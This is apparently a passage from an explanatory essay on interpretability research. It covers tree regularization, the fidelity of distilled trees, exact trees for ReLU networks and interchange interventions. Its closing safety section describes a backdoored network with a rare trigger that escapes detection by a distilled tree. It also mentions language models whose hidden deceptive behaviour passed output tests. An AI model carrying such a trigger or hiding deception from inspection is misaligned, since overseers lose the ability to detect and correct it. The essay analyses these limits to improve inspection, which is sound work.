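The network's probabilities can also vary in ways the tree doesn't describe. A patient's predicted risk could depend in a complicated way on all 35 features and the patient's whole history, provided it stays on the same side of the cut-off. A hospital that ranks patients by risk would be using this variation.

The penalty also does not apply to inputs outside the reference data, which can be most of the possible inputs. The signal-and-noise task, for example, has 14 on-off features, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible inputs at each time step. But the process that generates the data never turns certain features on together. Based on its published probabilities, it can produce 48 patterns for the seven signal features and 24 for the seven noise features, or 1,152 combinations. The tree gives an answer for all 16,384 inputs, but only about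 7% of those answers can be tested with the data.

The penalty doesn't discourage complexity in these gaps, but that doesn't mean training pushes complexity into them. The prediction loss may encourage it if a complicated probability fits the labels better.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Wu and colleagues drew their test patients from the same databases as their training patients, so their fidelity scores don't measure how closely the trees would match the network at a new hospital or after a change in treatment. Experiments on language models give some reason for concern. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) simplified parts of trained networks and checked whether the simplified versions still gave the same predictions as the originals on unfamiliar data.

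Friedman and colleagues first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to select which earlier symbols matter for the next prediction. The researchers compressed the numbers that control this selection to as few as four dimensions. The compressed version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but it often made different predictions on new arrangements, where the original was still almost always right.

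Another simplification forced the network to attend to a single earlier symbol. The simplified network matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. A simplified model can therefore make a network look either worse or better than it is, and matching the network on one kind of new data does not guarantee matching it on another.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions, and the simplified versions matched them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the network had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component lowered agreement on such names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

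Friedman and colleagues' explanation is that simplification keeps the strongest features of the network's internal values and loses weaker ones. In the bracket task, a strong feature was whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That is often enough on familiar data, but unfamiliar data may require the exact depth. A distilled tree could have the same weakness, since CART keeps only the tests that matter for many reference inputs. The comparison is indirect, because Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time and left the rest of the network in place, whereas a distilled tree replaces the whole network.

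Later work found the same problem in tools that researchers now use on language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the internal values at one layer as a combination of a few active features, and a transcoder imitates a layer's computation, also using a few active features. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested both tools on the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. Both became less faithful as the data moved further from the data used to build them. Faithfulness fell least on text from a different period, and more on text from a different subject area or deliberately difficult text.

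*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines how far two models can differ over a whole set of inputs, not just their average performance on test data. It uses a verifier, a program that proves how large the difference can be, and a search for inputs that make it large. For GPT-2, the gap was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. The search found actual inputs with growing gaps, so loose bounds in the proof cannot be the only cause.

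Verification would suit distilled trees well because each leaf covers a box in the input space, defined by limits on some of the features. A verifier could check whether the network's prediction ever differs from the leaf's inside that box. This might be practical for the group's smaller networks, and it would give direct evidence about all inputs. The published work on tree regularization reports only agreement on samples of data.

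### Same answers, different computations

Even if a tree agreed with the network on every input, it might not describe the network's internal steps. The following example, which is not from the literature, has two networks that each output yes only when two on-off features, a and b, are both on.

- The one-unit network has a single hidden unit, h = max(0, a + b − 1), and returns h.
- The two-unit network has hidden units u = max(0, a) and v = max(0, b), and returns max(0, u + v − 1).

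Since a and b are never negative, u equals a and v equals b, so the two networks return the same number for every input. They have the same distilled tree, which tests a and then, if a is on, tests b. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, both networks have an APL of 1.5 and a fidelity of 100%.

The two networks have different hidden units but give the same outputs, so measuring the outputs cannot distinguish them. The two-unit network stores a and b separately, so each test in the tree has a counterpart among its hidden units. In the one-unit network, h is 0 unless both a and b are on. When h is 0, it doesn't show whether a is on, so the tree's first test has no counterpart in this network.

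The same gap exists between a model and the thing it models. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a scientist could have a model that predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation that matches the model perfectly, and still be wrong about how the phenomenon works. If the explanation can take only one form, that form is an assumption. CART returns a tree whatever the network does, so getting a tree is not by itself evidence that the network or the disease works like one.

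Wu and colleagues offer another kind of evidence, the stability of the trees over repeated training runs, which they call "crucial to building trust in our method". On the signal-and-noise task, seven of the ten trees matched. They also report nearly identical trees for repeated sepsis runs, but did not publish those trees.

But with the random seed fixed, two networks that give the same answers to the reference inputs must produce the same tree, whatever their weights. In the tree that appeared in seven runs, every leaf is pure, so the tree reproduces its network's answers on all 5,000 points. If the printed counts hold for all seven runs, the seven networks gave identical answers, so their trees had to match. The matching trees are useful evidence that training leads to a consistent rule, but they don't show whether the seven networks apply that rule in the same way.

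Networks that learn the same task can work differently. Friedman and colleagues cite studies showing that small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, use a variety of algorithms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, that several mechanisms may explain the same behavior.

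### Exact trees

For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero when they are off, an algorithm can build a tree that gives the same output as the network on every input. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function of the input. The tree therefore tests whether each unit is on, one at a time and layer by layer, and has a linear function in each leaf.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every ReLU network without recurrent connections. Nguyen and colleagues describe an algorithm that constructs one, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does the same for networks that control machines.

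The tests in these trees correspond to units switching on or off inside the network. In the example above, the exact tree for the one-unit network tests whether a + b exceeds 1, while the exact tree for the two-unit network first tests whether a and b are each above 0. Exact trees can therefore distinguish networks that share the same distilled tree.

The drawback is size. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) cites an upper limit of 2ᵀ linear pieces for a network with T units. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 10 units can represent 1,024 leaves and 20 units can represent more than a million. Many on-off patterns never occur in a given network, so the actual number of pieces is below the limit, but finding and storing the patterns that do occur is still difficult.

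The networks that Wu and colleagues trained on tabular data have 512 leaky ReLU hidden units. Like ReLU, leaky ReLU has two linear pieces, so these networks can be converted exactly into trees. One path through an exact tree could have up to 512 tests on hidden units, plus one for the final answer. Each test would compare a weighted sum of up to 17 features with a threshold. The best regional trees for the same data have an APL below 8, and each of their tests uses one feature.

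In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed a faster conversion that also covers convolutional and recurrent networks. They acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, and that image tasks may still be too large for the method. They use the trees to calculate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, rather than asking people to read them. For networks with smooth units, such as the group's medical networks, the method can give only an approximation, and a good one may need many more linear pieces.

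### Testing the internal steps

Looking for the tree's tests inside the network requires changing the network's internal values and observing the effect. Barez and colleagues recommend a method called interchange intervention, which comes from research on causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system. Applied to a distilled tree, it would work as follows:

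1. Pick one test in the tree and a place in the network that might store its result, such as a group of hidden units.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, that give different results on this test.
3. Run the network on the source and record the values at the chosen place.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the values at that place with the recorded ones.
5. Work out the tree's answer for the base when only the result of the chosen test changes, and compare it with the network's new answer.
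6. Repeat this for many pairs and report how often the answers match.

The method can distinguish the two small networks, but fidelity cannot. The base input has a off and b on, the source input has a on and b off, and both get a no. If the tree's test on a uses the result from the source, both features count as on and the tree's answer changes to yes. In the two-unit network, replacing u with its value from the source gives u = 1 and v = 1, so the output also changes to yes. In the one-unit network, h is 0 for both inputs, so replacing it leaves the answer at no.

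A full experiment would also need controls. If researchers try enough places in a large network, some will match the tree by chance, so they should choose the place using one set of input pairs and measure agreement on another. They should also repeat the procedure on networks trained without the tree penalty. If the penalty makes the internal steps more tree-like, penalized networks should match their trees more often than unpenalized ones do, even when the trees are similar in size and fidelity.

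No one appears to have published such an experiment on a tree-regularized network. The 2026 results on sparse autoencoders and transcoders address a different question, how closely these tools reproduce a language model's internal values. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of simplified models among the field's open problems and call interchange intervention a promising way to address it.

They add that the same method could serve as a training objective that rewards the network when its answers change after a swap as the tree predicts. Combined with tree regularization, this objective would act directly on the network's internal steps. It would also restrict how the network can compute its answers, and no experiment has measured how much that would reduce accuracy.

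### Could the method help with AI safety?

The gap between a network's answers and its internal steps matters most to people who want to inspect AI systems for dangerous behavior. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, the 2019 forum post on tree regularization, distinguishes between following a single decision and understanding an algorithm well enough to run it on paper after studying it for a few hours. Tree regularization helps people follow single decisions. The writer argues that, for safety, the reasons for particular decisions matter less in the long run than knowing that a system isn't "running any bad cognitive policies".

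Wu and colleagues report that the tree and the network agree 85–90% of the time, and a commenter asked how to interpret the network the rest of the time. The writer conceded that it was "hard to see how we could use it to benefit alignment", but defended the more modest idea that a penalty might make networks easier to look inside, even if nobody uses the tree itself. The writer had no good answer when the commenter then asked what would happen if something went wrong in one of the 10–15% of cases where the tree and the network disagree.

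The commenter's objection is strong because dangerous behavior is likely to be rare. Suppose someone has tampered with a network so that it behaves normally unless an unusual trigger appears in the input. If the reference data doesn't contain the trigger, the network has the same APL and fidelity as one that gives the same normal answers and has no trigger. If the trigger appears in a few hundred of 100,000 records, a minimum leaf size of 1,000 can still keep it out of the tree.

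Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism missing from a simplified model, such as one for deception, may still exist in the original. They also describe language models with hidden deceptive behavior that standard tests of outputs had missed but other researchers detected from the models' internal values. Fitting a tree only to outputs would not use that evidence.

The writer's more modest hope, that a penalty could make networks easier to inspect, is still a reasonable general aim. The APL penalty is an indirect way to do this, because networks with very different internal workings can have the same APL. Penalties on the weights or hidden units change the internal workings directly. Barez and colleagues include training with sparse weights among the current methods for building more interpretable networks.

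Scale is another obstacle. One commenter expected that a complex task such as image classification would need a large tree to be accurate, even with the penalty. Wu and colleagues' experiments on small pictures of digits and clothing partly support this, since a strong penalty removed the network's accuracy advantage over a plain decision tree. Language models, the main concern of current safety research, produce long texts instead of yes-or-no answers, and their inputs have no obvious short list of features for a tree to test.
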